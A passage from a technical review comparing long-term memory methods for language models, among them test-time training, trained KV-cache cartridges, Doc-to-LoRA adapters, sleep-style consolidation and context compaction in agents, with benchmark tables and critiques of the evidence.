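| One full-attention layer in six | 100 | 93 | 88 | 69 | 21 | 29 | 6 |
| Sliding window only | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Mamba 2 with window | 99 | 49 | 26 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Gated DeltaNet with window | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Key-value test-time training with window | 98 | 43 | 22 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
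| TTT-E2E | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| *Share of the text inside the window* | *100* | *50* | *25* | *12.5* | *6.25* | *6.25* | *6.25* |

At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E found 6% of the passkeys and full attention found 99%. TTT-E2E's scores closely follow the share of the text inside its 8,000-token window. A model that found every passkey inside the window and none outside it would get almost exactly these scores, if passkeys can be anywhere in the text. A model with only the sliding window and no long-term memory did just as well.

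The number test supports this reading. All five models that rely on the window scored 43% at 16,000 tokens, 27% or 28% at 32,000, 16% at 64,000 and 5% at 128,000. Their memories are so different that their scores would be unlikely to match this closely unless they had all found only the needles still in the window.

The failure happens because the updates don't store the details, even though the state has room for them. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the updated MLPs in the three-billion-weight model with a formula that gives about 346 million 32-bit numbers. Zhou's limit for a state of this size is hundreds of millions of random pairs, and a text of 128,000 tokens can contain only about 43,000.

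### Low loss without recall

Loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few tokens in an ordinary text depend on an exact detail from far back. If a model has completely forgotten a random seven-digit number and has to guess among ten million possibilities, the total loss for the text rises by $\ln 10^7$, or about 16. Over 128,000 tokens, this raises the average by about 0.00013. The improvement from 2.827 to 2.805 in the comparison at 8,000 tokens is about 175 times as large, so predicting every token slightly better easily makes up for the loss added by forgetting the number.

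The inner loop makes the same tradeoff. It reduces the average loss of a batch, so a pattern that helps predict hundreds of tokens changes the weights much more than a number that occurs once. Later updates can weaken any trace the number left. The outer loop trains the starting weights to produce useful updates, and remembering an irrelevant number is rarely useful in ordinary books. A needle is deliberately unrelated to the text around it, so a detail that mattered to the rest of the text might survive better.

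Low loss is also weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention comes from early tokens. The model is already ahead during the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update, and the gap is small near the end of the text. Tandon and colleagues attribute the early lead to TTT-E2E's starting weights, which only have to suit the current batch because later updates will adapt them, whereas full attention uses one set of weights that has to work at every position in the text.

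Lee and colleagues read the loss values off the published graph and found that the gap stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens. They point out that TTT-E2E has more memory per text than the model it is compared with, about 50% more at 8,000 tokens. But the extra memory can't explain the lead before the first update, when the extra weights don't yet contain anything from the text.

In their own method, called sleep, the advantage grows as the model reads. After every 256 tokens, the model rereads them and refines their stored keys and values. With one extra pass, it needed 2.1 times fewer tokens of unfamiliar code to reach the loss an ordinary model had at 16,000 tokens. Sleep keeps the whole KV cache, so it helps the model use its context better but doesn't make room for a longer one.

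The comparison with a plain sliding window is better evidence that TTT-E2E remembers something. Both models can look up only the last 8,000 tokens, yet at 128,000 tokens the plain window has the highest loss of all the models and TTT-E2E has the lowest. The loss also depends on how many layers the model updates, which would be hard to explain if the updates carried nothing useful from the distant text. They probably carry information that recurs, such as character names, vocabulary and style.

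NVIDIA compares test-time training to the brain and retrieval to a notepad, and argues that productivity depends mostly on the brain. It is reasonable to hope this holds for an assistant that has to learn a client's taste from hundreds of small reactions. However, the experiments measure how well the model predicts the text of books, and a lower loss on books doesn't show that it would get better at a job.

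### The cost of training and serving

Training TTT-E2E takes 3.4 times as long as training with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most training happens, but training at 128,000 tokens is 1.2 times as fast as with full attention. Much of the slowdown at short lengths comes from the standard fast implementation of attention, which doesn't support gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues suggest two fixes that they did not try. One is to write an implementation that does support them, and the other is to start from an ordinary trained model and add the outer loop only at the end.

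Serving many users also becomes harder. A chip normally loads a model's weights once and uses them for a whole group of users, but with TTT-E2E each user has a different version of the updated MLPs. By Lee and colleagues' formula, each version takes up 1.4 gigabytes, and the window's KV cache takes up another 2.7 gigabytes. The total of 4.1 gigabytes is still much less than the 43 gigabytes that full attention would need for 128,000 tokens in this model.

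### Attempts to regain recall

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to improve recall in test-time training. Three of them build on LaCT, a version of the key-value exercise that updates the memory once per large chunk of text. The key-value model in the table above is also based on LaCT.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) presents E²-TTT, which despite its name doesn't use TTT-E2E's next-token loss. LaCT averages the momentum over a chunk, so it loses some information about the order of the tokens. E²-TTT calculates how much each token's gradient should count by the end of the chunk, given the momentum and forgetting at every later token. This takes about as much computation as LaCT. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens, with a window of 512, and measured the percentage of needles found:

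| Model | Passkey, 2,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | Number in an essay, 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window only | 26.8 | 6.8 | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| LaCT | 100.0 | 37.4 | 3.0 | 91.4 | 80.6 | 5.6 |
| E²-TTT | 95.6 | 95.4 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 87.6 | 40.6 |

When the text is 16,000 tokens long, the window covers only about 3% of it, so nearly all of E²-TTT's passkey score comes from its memory. This recall fades quickly in the harder test with an essay. On questions about real documents cut to 2,000 tokens, E²-TTT averaged 43.6%, LaCT 36.7%, and full attention 53.3%.

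These results also suggest that Tandon and colleagues' scores depend partly on how they trained their models. LaCT found every passkey in a text four times as long as its window, while the model that Tandon and colleagues trained with their version of the key-value exercise found none outside the window. Their models trained mostly on texts exactly as long as the window, where attention could look up everything, so the memory was never needed for recall. A TTT-E2E model trained with a much shorter window might learn to store more details. Tandon and colleagues tested shorter windows but measured only the loss.

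*Double-Take* (Raghavan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of failed recall in LaCT. A single update writes many key-value pairs at once, and those with similar keys interfere. Each write also links a key only to the value at the same position, so the memory can't connect a name with the word after it. Double-Take makes several partial updates per chunk and mixes each key with those of the two preceding positions. In a controlled test where a key and its value were at different positions, the extra updates alone left recall at 10%, which is chance. Adding the key mixing raised it to 92%.

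The improved memory still fills up quickly. Each part could hold about 32 pairs, as many as its keys have dimensions. Raghavan and colleagues worked only with such artificial tests and DNA, so the gain in recall on ordinary text is unknown. TTT-E2E should be less affected by the missing links, because predicting the next token already connects neighbouring positions, but it also makes only one update per batch.

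*ANCHOR* (William, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts an existing model instead of training a new one. It replaces the full attention in Llama-3.1-8B with a 512-token window and a test-time-training memory. Turning off the memories in the first two and last four of the 32 layers raised the perplexity from 10 to 488, while turning off the other 26 did no harm. The method therefore keeps only those six and has them share storage, which reduces the memory from 201 to 12.6 megabytes.

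On three recall tests, the converted Llama model averaged 41.6%, compared with 29.6% for the window alone and 75.6% for full attention. The memory therefore recovered about a quarter of the loss from replacing full attention with the window. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 35.5%, 33.3% and 70.9%, so the memory recovered only 6% of the loss. Keeping the full 201 megabytes added less than two points for Llama and about three for Mistral, which again suggests that how these models write to memory limits them more than the memory's size does.

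Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, retracts an earlier claim that an exact store for surprising tokens improved needle scores by up to 23 percentage points. The labels had been shifted by one position, which let the models copy an answer they were already reading. In 2,250 corrected trials, the models found no needles. The filter that selects tokens for the store also tended to miss needles near the start of a text, because the memory has learned nothing yet and every token is surprising. The models had only 15.8 million weights, so larger ones might do better. But *Modular TTT* (2026), which tested related designs with up to 1.45 billion weights, also concludes that their memories are "not yet reliable exact-recall mechanisms".

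Another option is to keep full attention and add weight updates. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, trained existing models a little further so that some of their MLPs could store links between each position and the next. When a prompt arrives, the model calculates one update from up to the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, writes the answer with the changed weights and then restores the old ones. Although attention could already look up every token, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average RULER score by 3.9 points at lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and its LongBench v2 score by 5.6 points.

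## Training a compact memory in advance: Cartridges and Doc-to-LoRA

TTT-E2E has to learn from a text while reading it. If a model will use the same text many times, as with a codebase or a patient's medical record, it can process the text at length beforehand and keep a small memory of it. This takes much more computation at the start, but the memory can hold details that TTT-E2E loses.

### Cartridges: a trained KV cache

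*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the KV cache of a long text with a much smaller one trained by gradient descent. A cartridge has the same form as the cache of a text of $p$ tokens, but its keys and values don't have to match any real tokens. The model's weights stay frozen. With $p$ = 2,048, a cartridge for Llama-3-8B takes up 268 megabytes, while the full cache of a 100,000-token text takes up 13.1 gigabytes.

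The obvious way to train a cartridge is next-token prediction on the text itself. A cartridge trained this way memorised financial documents almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did badly on questions about anything other than the wording. TTT-E2E had the opposite problem, in that it could predict a text without recalling its details.

The method that worked, self-study, trains the cartridge on conversations about the text:

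1. The system picks a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. The model reads the chunk and writes a question or request about it. One of five kinds of general instruction guides it, such as asking for a summary or a practical use.
3. A second copy of the model, which also sees the chunk, answers.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the cartridge $Z$ so that the model with the cartridge, but without the chunk, makes the same predictions as the model that can see the chunk.

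The last step minimises

$$\sum_{(x,c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(\cdot\mid c,x_{<i})\;\|\;F_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)$$

where $c$ is the chunk, $x$ is the conversation, $F$ is the model's prediction for the next token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two predictions differ. This is called context distillation. The cartridge learns how likely the model found every possible next token, which is more information than the one token it wrote. On a translation test, this raised the score from 24.9 to 33.5 compared with next-token prediction on the same conversations.

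### Accuracy and cost

On questions about medical records (LongHealth), cartridges matched the model with the full text in context while using up to 10 times less memory. On questions about research papers (QASPER), they used up to 100 times less, although that test measured only how well the model predicted the reference answers. Across the benchmarks, cartridges used 38.6 times less memory on average, which let one chip produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second when serving many users. Methods that compress an existing cache without this training lost quality even when they only halved its size.

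The translation test, MTOB, measures something closer to learning a skill. The model has to translate from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using a textbook of 484,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has a window of 128,000 tokens, but because self-study works in chunks, the researchers could train a cartridge on the whole book. With the cartridge, the model scored up to 11.0 points higher than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context, and about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version that people had cut down to the relevant parts.

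The drawback of working in chunks is that neither copy of the model is given more than 4,096 tokens of the text at once, so no training conversation can draw on both page 3 and page 200. The model has to connect such distant pages when it answers, using whatever the cartridge holds about each.

For an eight-billion-weight model, training a cartridge that matches full context takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips. That is about 1,600 times the chip time that Singh's formulas give for reading 128,000 tokens once. Much of the training time goes into the synthetic conversations. *Cartridges++* (2026), a follow-up, lists between 130,872 and 640,000 question-answer pairs per dataset.

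Epoch AI estimates a workday at 100,000 tokens. An assistant could train one cartridge each night on what it had read that day. Ten billion tokens would take 100,000 such runs, or about 400,000 chip-hours. At the average memory saving, the cartridges would take up 34 terabytes instead of 1.31 petabytes, though the total would still grow every day.

### Doc-to-LoRA: an adapter in one pass

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, Sakana AI, 2026) trains a second network once to do what context distillation does, which avoids training a new memory for each document. The network then turns any document into an adapter, a small change to the model's weights, in a fraction of a second.

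The adapter is a LoRA, which changes a large weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin ones:

$$W'=W+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}B_kA_k$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned scale and $k$ indexes the document's chunks, each up to 8,000 tokens long. The model first reads a chunk, and the second network then attends to the vectors the model produces in each layer. Each of eight learned queries produces one row of $A_k$ and one column of $B_k$. The rows act like keys and the columns like values, so the adapter sums memories as plain linear attention does and can suffer from the same interference.

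Charakorn and colleagues mainly tested Gemma 2 with two billion weights, where each chunk adds about 4.8 megabytes to the adapter. The summed adapter can't take up more space than the matrices it changes, about 1.1 gigabytes in total, so its size is fixed beyond roughly two million tokens.

The table shows each score as a percentage of the same model's score with the document in its context. The 2WikiMultihopQA, MultiFieldQA and QASPER documents are up to 32,000 tokens long. When a document didn't fit in the context, the comparison score is based on a truncated version.

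| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on generated questions | Distillation on the test question itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD, short passages | 86.6% | 65.0% | 98.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7% | 74.5% | 90.1% |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.1% | 52.8% | 104.1% |
| QASPER | 53.4% | 48.0% | 94.5% |
| Time per document | 0.1–0.2 seconds | 7–11 minutes | 9–42 seconds |

On two of the three long-document tests, Doc-to-LoRA lost about half of the performance the model had with the text in context. One likely reason is that its longest training document had only 2,344 tokens. With a different model, Mistral-7B, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor ordinary distillation did better on long documents than a model that had never seen them. Charakorn and colleagues do not explain the Mistral-7B result.

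The comparison with ordinary distillation is better evidence about speed than about quality, because the distilled adapters learned from 25 to 100 generated questions per document, while a cartridge learns from more than 100,000. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would outperform their method if it used hundreds or thousands of questions.

Training the second network took about five days on eight H200 chips, or 960 chip-hours, and a new network has to be trained for each new model. Roughly 240 cartridges could be trained with the same compute, so Doc-to-LoRA makes more sense for thousands of documents that each get a few questions, while Cartridges suit a few documents that many people use.

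### MemFold: 256 vectors per question

*MemFold* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compresses a user's history into a fixed number of vectors, normally 256. When a question arrives, the model reads the whole history and writes a text memory of what is relevant to that question, including preferences that have changed. A small network compresses this text into the vectors, and the model answers using only the vectors and the question.

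The researchers first train the model to write the text memory and to read the vectors. They then reward it for answering questions correctly. A frozen copy of the model that still has the text memory also scores each answer, and training reinforces the tokens to which this copy assigns a higher probability than the model with the vectors does.

The questions cover users' preferences (PersonaMem) and facts from many past conversations (LongMemEval). The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Trained" means the model received the same kind of reward training but kept the full history in its context.

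| Model | PersonaMem-128K, full history | Full history, trained | MemFold | LongMemEval, full history | MemFold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.9 | 58.4 | 88.4 | 26.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0 | 62.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 65.7 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 38.6 |

PersonaMem is a multiple-choice test, so a score of 4.3% is far worse than guessing, and the untrained models are poor baselines. MemFold still leads the trained models by a wide margin, but the vectors contribute little to that lead. In a separate comparison, MemFold scored 87.9% with the vectors and 85.5% when it answered directly from the text memory. Most of the gain must therefore come from picking out the relevant facts and learning to use them.

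MemFold also rereads the whole history for every question. On PersonaMem-128K, that is about 124,000 tokens, more than 99% of the tokens it uses. The vectors shorten only what the model reads in the last step.

### Google's sleep framework

On 27 October 2026, Google announced a method that moves recent context into a model's weights while the model isn't receiving new input. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents it as a way to learn new facts without forgetting old ones. The paper *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The method is unrelated to the one, also called sleep, that Lee and colleagues tested.

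The model has a chain of MLPs that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. A fast MLP picks up new material quickly but soon overwrites it. Before each overwrite, the model goes through a consolidation phase:

1. It calculates the next update to the fast MLP but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small adapter to the next slower MLP.
3. It trains only this adapter, so that the model with the update and the adapter behaves like the model before the update. The training text comes from the model itself, so it no longer needs the original.
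4. It applies the update and clears the temporary adapters in the fast MLP.

In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new material. It trains copies of itself on the most promising ones and learns to write more texts like those that improved a copy's performance.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the full method on facts from short Wikipedia passages, with the passages removed when the model answered. A model that had never seen the passages got 31.9% of the questions right. After one training run on 200 passages, plain fine-tuning reached 32.0%, an earlier method in which the model writes its own training data (SEAL) reached 43.2%, and sleep reached 46.2%. Sleep without dreaming scored only 36.2%, so the practice texts that dreaming produces matter a great deal, as the synthetic conversations do for cartridges. Even with the full method, the model got more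 than half of the questions wrong, although they are easy with the passage in view.

The growing number of weights is meant to keep new knowledge from overwriting old, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers tested the method without this growth only on mathematical reasoning, where scores fell by about one point. They also suggest that, in practice, the extra weights be set aside at the start and switched on one group at a time, which would limit the memory's capacity as in any other fixed-size state.

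### Knowing the questions in advance

Self-study doesn't require the actual questions in advance, but it helps to cover the kinds of request users will make. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0 on Kalamang and from 43.6% to 48.4% on medical questions, with no clear gain on research papers. These instructions are the same for every text.

Doc-to-LoRA is also meant for questions it hasn't seen, but its best result on long texts came from an easier task, a needle test. It recalled a four-digit number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times Gemma 2's window, and less reliably from longer ones. For this test, the second network was trained on only one question, "What is the special magic number?", and was then tested on the same question, so it only had to store the number, about 13 bits, and could discard the rest of the text.

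A similar advantage probably explains sleep's most striking result, an almost perfect score that Behrouz and colleagues report at ten million tokens on BABILong, which scatters a few relevant facts through long books. The model had first trained on the benchmark's own kinds of question. Without that training, it and the other small models did substantially worse.

MemFold goes furthest because it builds its memory after the question arrives. Its 256 vectors therefore only need to hold the information for one answer, and accuracy barely changed between 128 and 512 vectors.

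A memory can also worsen answers to questions unrelated to it. Charakorn and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA only the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked questions about unrelated passages. The model's score fell from 20.1% to 9.6%, probably because every training question had been about the document. Cartridges do less damage. Accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as researchers made the cartridges larger, but it fell to 45.3% when they trained adapters instead. *Cartridges++* mixes general instructions into the training to try to prevent such failures.

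### Adding new experience

A cartridge can't absorb a new document without more training, so the simplest solution is to train another cartridge for it. Gou points out that such caches are also tied to a model version. A company that switches to a better model every few months would have to retrain all its cartridges or keep the old model running.

Doc-to-LoRA can add a chunk in one pass, without gradient descent. Because the adapter is a sum of parts from each chunk, a system that stored the parts separately could also remove an outdated chunk by subtracting its part. With MemFold, new messages are added to the history and the model reads them next time, which takes more compute as the history grows.

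Sleep does retrain the model, but automatically, as part of normal operation. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim. The model writes each new text into its weights and learns which layers to change by being rewarded for taking in the new text and for not forgetting earlier ones. Neither method has to keep the original texts. Discarding them saves storage, but then nobody can go back to them to check a detail the model has lost.

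### Combining memories

Eyuboglu and colleagues joined two cartridges, each holding a company report of about 100,000 tokens, by placing one after the other in the cache without further training. On questions that needed both reports, the model predicted the answers better with the joined cartridges than with either cartridge alone or with as much of the reports as fitted in its window.

This doesn't extend to large collections. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) compares the result with a later one from *Cartridges at Scale* (2026). With 20 separately trained cartridges, accuracy on five-option questions was 26.0%, compared with 20% for guessing. It rose to 77.8% when each cartridge was trained alongside material from some of the other sources. This is awkward for an assistant that makes one cartridge a day, because Friday's material doesn't exist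 when Monday's cartridge is trained. Unrelated texts might serve the same purpose, since the training mainly has to make the cartridge usable alongside others.

Doc-to-LoRA is designed to combine chunks, but the evidence that many of them work together comes mostly from the needle test, where only one chunk mattered. MemFold relies on its text memory, which can combine facts from any part of the history.

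Sleep keeps everything in one network. In one test, a model learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang. With three levels of consolidation, it did nearly as well on both as when it learned each alone, while a model that relied on its context fell back to roughly its untrained level. Cartridges and fine-tuning each did worse than that model on at least one of the languages. This is the best evidence here that new skills can accumulate without erasing old ones, though the test covered only two languages.

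### Between context and training

MemFold and sleep both make it hard to distinguish a longer context from training. In MemFold, a user's history never changes the weights, so what the model knows about that user comes from context. But the model can use the vectors in that context only because it was trained earlier on other histories. Without the training step that teaches it to read the vectors, accuracy on PersonaMem-128K fell from 87.9% to 46.2%.

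Sleep turns what a model has learned in context into lasting changes to its weights. This is training on experience, even though it happens while the model is in use and relies on text the model wrote. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes an intermediate form, in which the model goes over old tokens several times before they leave the attention cache and refines a set of temporary weights. More passes improved its reasoning about text it could no longer look up.

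Where a memory is stored and how the system makes it are separate choices. A cartridge sits in the KV cache, like any context, but gradient descent produces it. A Doc-to-LoRA adapter changes the weights, but the system needs only one reading of the document to make it. If a cartridge let an assistant learn a job, supporters of long contexts and supporters of training could both cite the result, because the model's weights stay frozen but making the cartridge takes 30 minutes of gradient descent.

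## Letting the model summarise itself: compaction and managed context

Most AI agents in use today don't rely on trained memories like these. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. When its context gets too long, the model writes a summary in ordinary text and continues from it. This is called compaction, and *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach in recent agent systems. It needs no special training, and people can usually read the summary, but every summary leaves something out.

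### One compaction cycle

Anthropic offers compaction to developers as a setting. Anthropic's *Compaction*, the documentation for it, describes four steps:

1. The system detects that the input has passed a limit, by default 150,000 tokens.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The system places the summary in a marked block.
4. The model continues from the summary. On later requests, the system drops everything before the block.

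The default prompt includes a warning that the summary will replace the raw history and an instruction to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings". Developers can substitute their own prompt, for instance one that stresses variable names and technical decisions. A newer version, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, can also keep the last few turns word for word and write the summary in the background while work continues. OpenAI's similar feature carries the old state forward in an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read, so developers can't check what it kept.

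The default limit is far below the million tokens that current models accept. According to *Slipstream*, agent systems compact early because accuracy drops as the context fills up. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction usually removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, which would leave 1,500 to 15,000 out of 150,000. What the model keeps also varies from run to run, especially with longer contexts.

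### How losses compound

A summary with a fixed maximum length has the same limit as any other fixed-size memory. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent with a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result. The agent will eventually lose some of the results.

Losses compound over repeated cycles because each new summary draws on the previous one. If each cycle keeps 95% of the details that will later matter, the share of the earliest details that survives $n$ cycles is $0.95^n$, which is 60% after ten cycles and 36% after twenty. At Epoch AI's estimate of 100,000 tokens per workday, six months of work would take about 83 cycles of 150,000 tokens, and only 1.4% of the first cycle's details would remain. If each cycle kept 99%, 43% would remain. Recent details survive more often because they have been through fewer cycles. If the same number of details arrives in every cycle, a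 95% retention rate leaves 61% of all of them after twenty cycles.

This calculation assumes that each cycle carries the same independent 5% risk of losing a detail, no matter how often that detail has already survived, but real summaries don't behave like that. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules that an agent received at the start of a programming task. The agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, without using the internet, and with an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

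The measured figures imply that the first compaction kept about two thirds of the rules and that each later one kept about 93% of what remained. If every compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have survived ten cycles. The first summary therefore matters much more than a constant rate of loss would suggest. Later compactions probably keep more because a rule in the summary is one line in a short text, whereas before it was one line among 160,000 tokens or more.

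Independence also fails in a less helpful way, because mistakes carry over from one summary to the next. If a summary presents a guess as a fact, the next one will probably repeat it, and the model no longer has the original text to check it against.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured the loss from a single, very strong compression. Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then answered questions about 20 of them. It got eight right and said the information for the other twelve was gone, rather than making up answers. The 40% score probably overstates how much the summary preserved. At about 55 characters per fact, 3,000 characters have room for only 54 facts, or 2.7% of the list. Either the facts followed patterns that the summary could state briefly, or the model already knew some of them from training.

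### What compaction costs in long runs

Losing details doesn't always make the work worse. Salle and colleagues had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, and varied how full the context could get before compaction. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at a limit of 160,000 tokens, but only about once or twice at 380,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, scored about the same at both limits. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

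Salle and colleagues attribute the small effect to the tasks, in which the goal never changes and the agent can reread its progress from files on disk. But rules and preferences often exist only in the context. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as specifications of what to build. The performance test covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed a moderate loss.

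Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run of each partway through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with at most as many actions as the successful run had needed from that point. It solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

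The result depended strongly on the type of task and on when the compaction happened:

| Progress at compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, current files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

In web search, everything the agent has found is in the context, so a late compaction risks losing more, whereas in coding much of the progress is in the files. At the 25% mark, the summary added nothing to what the agent could learn from the files, and even at 75% the files alone were enough for 72% of the tasks. These results support Salle and colleagues' explanation.

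However, some of the loss isn't due to compaction. Chen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent had solved every time, and some of those successes were probably lucky. Even with its full history, an agent would sometimes need more actions than one successful run took. The summaries were also very short. The coding histories at the 25% mark averaged only 2,300 tokens, so a summary a tenth as long is a single paragraph. In real use, a 10% summary of a 150,000-token history has room for much more.

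When a summary left out information or progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent was more likely to stop too early with a wrong answer. An agent can sometimes make up for missing information by searching again, but it has little reason to do so if the summary states a false conclusion.

### An external record with an index: Memex(RL)

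Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before compressing it and mentioning the file in the summary. This didn't improve the scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Storage outside the model isn't subject to the recall limit of a fixed-size state, but an agent that has lost a detail may have no indication that it should look it up.

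Memex(RL), a March 2026 system from the consulting company Accenture, trains the agent to do so and gives it two additional tools (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *MEMEX(RL)*, 2026). One archives parts of the history under short labels and replaces the context with a brief summary and an index of the labels. The other takes a label and restores the archived text to the context word for word. In the paper's example, an agent fixing a bug in a mathematics library replaces six steps totalling about 5,400 tokens with a 300-token summary. One of the six index entries points to the line where a particular function begins, so the agent doesn't have to search for it again.

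The design limits how much the agent has to read at each step. If the summary has at most $\tau$ tokens and the agent fetches at most $B$ blocks of at most $L$ tokens each, the working context (everything apart from the fixed instructions and the task) is at most

$$\tau+BL$$

A 300-token summary and five blocks of 1,000 tokens come to 5,300 tokens, however long the history is. Wang and colleagues also prove that such an agent can do as well as one that sees its full history, provided the summary always leads it to the few blocks that matter.

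That condition is hard to meet with a large archive, because the index is part of the summary and has to stay short while the archive grows. At 50 tokens per entry, as in the example, an archive of ten billion tokens split into blocks of 1,000 would need an index of 500 million tokens. An index of indexes would avoid this, but the agent would need several lookups to reach a block and could choose the wrong entry at each one.

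The training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices from the better attempts more likely. An attempt earns a reward for success, minus penalties for letting the working context exceed 8,000 tokens, repeating identical tool calls and writing malformed ones. All parts of an attempt, including the summaries, share the final reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, which they changed to depend on memory. The agent could look around the room only once, and the system cut every summary to 300 tokens, so the agent had to archive the names of places and fetch them later. Training raised the success rate from 24.2% to 85.6% and lowered the peak working context from about 16,900 to 9,600 tokens. The agent also archived less often, about three times per game instead of 6.5, and fetched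 six or seven times instead of once. These results are good evidence that an agent can learn when to look things up. They don't show whether this works better than keeping the whole history in a long context, because the comparison is with the same agent before training.

### Searching the text with code: Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps a long input out of the model's context from the start by storing it as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only basic information about the input, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to search the text or split it up, and the code can call another copy of the model, or a smaller one, on each piece. To count the complaints in 10,000 customer messages, for example, the model could write a loop that calls a smaller model on each message and adds up the answers.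 The results stay in variables, and the main model sees only a short preview of them.

The table shows scores with GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens. OpenCode, a coding agent, could read the text from a file in this test.

| Method | Questions about code, 23,000–4.2 million tokens | Web research, 6–11 million | OOLONG, 131,000 | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with the text in context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
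| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls to other copies | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on web research because the documents don't fit in its window. The two OOLONG tests do fit, so they are the fairest comparison with plain long context. OOLONG asks questions whose answers depend on nearly every line of the text, and OOLONG-Pairs asks about nearly every pair of entries. The recursive method gained 12 points on OOLONG and 58 on OOLONG-Pairs. On the other two tests OpenCode did slightly better, so most of the benefit there probably comes from keeping the text where code can search it. The compaction scores are probably a little low, because Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money.

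The OOLONG results are relevant to learning on the job. If a client's taste shows only across three hundred small reactions, no single search can find it, but a program could go through them all and compare them. This is affordable for hundreds of items, but answering a question that depends on every line of a ten-billion-token record would require reading the whole record. On web research, the method cost $0.99 per question, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read every document, because the model could skip most of the text.

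GPT-5 used the method without special training. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with eight billion weights on 1,000 selected transcripts of a larger model using the method, which raised its scores on the four tests by a median of 28%. Separately, they rewarded a model with four billion weights for correct answers on MRCR, with two needles in 64,000 tokens. The learned skill carried over to eight needles in a million tokens, which suggests that a search strategy learned on short texts can still work on much longer ones.

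### Editing the context: Context Language Models

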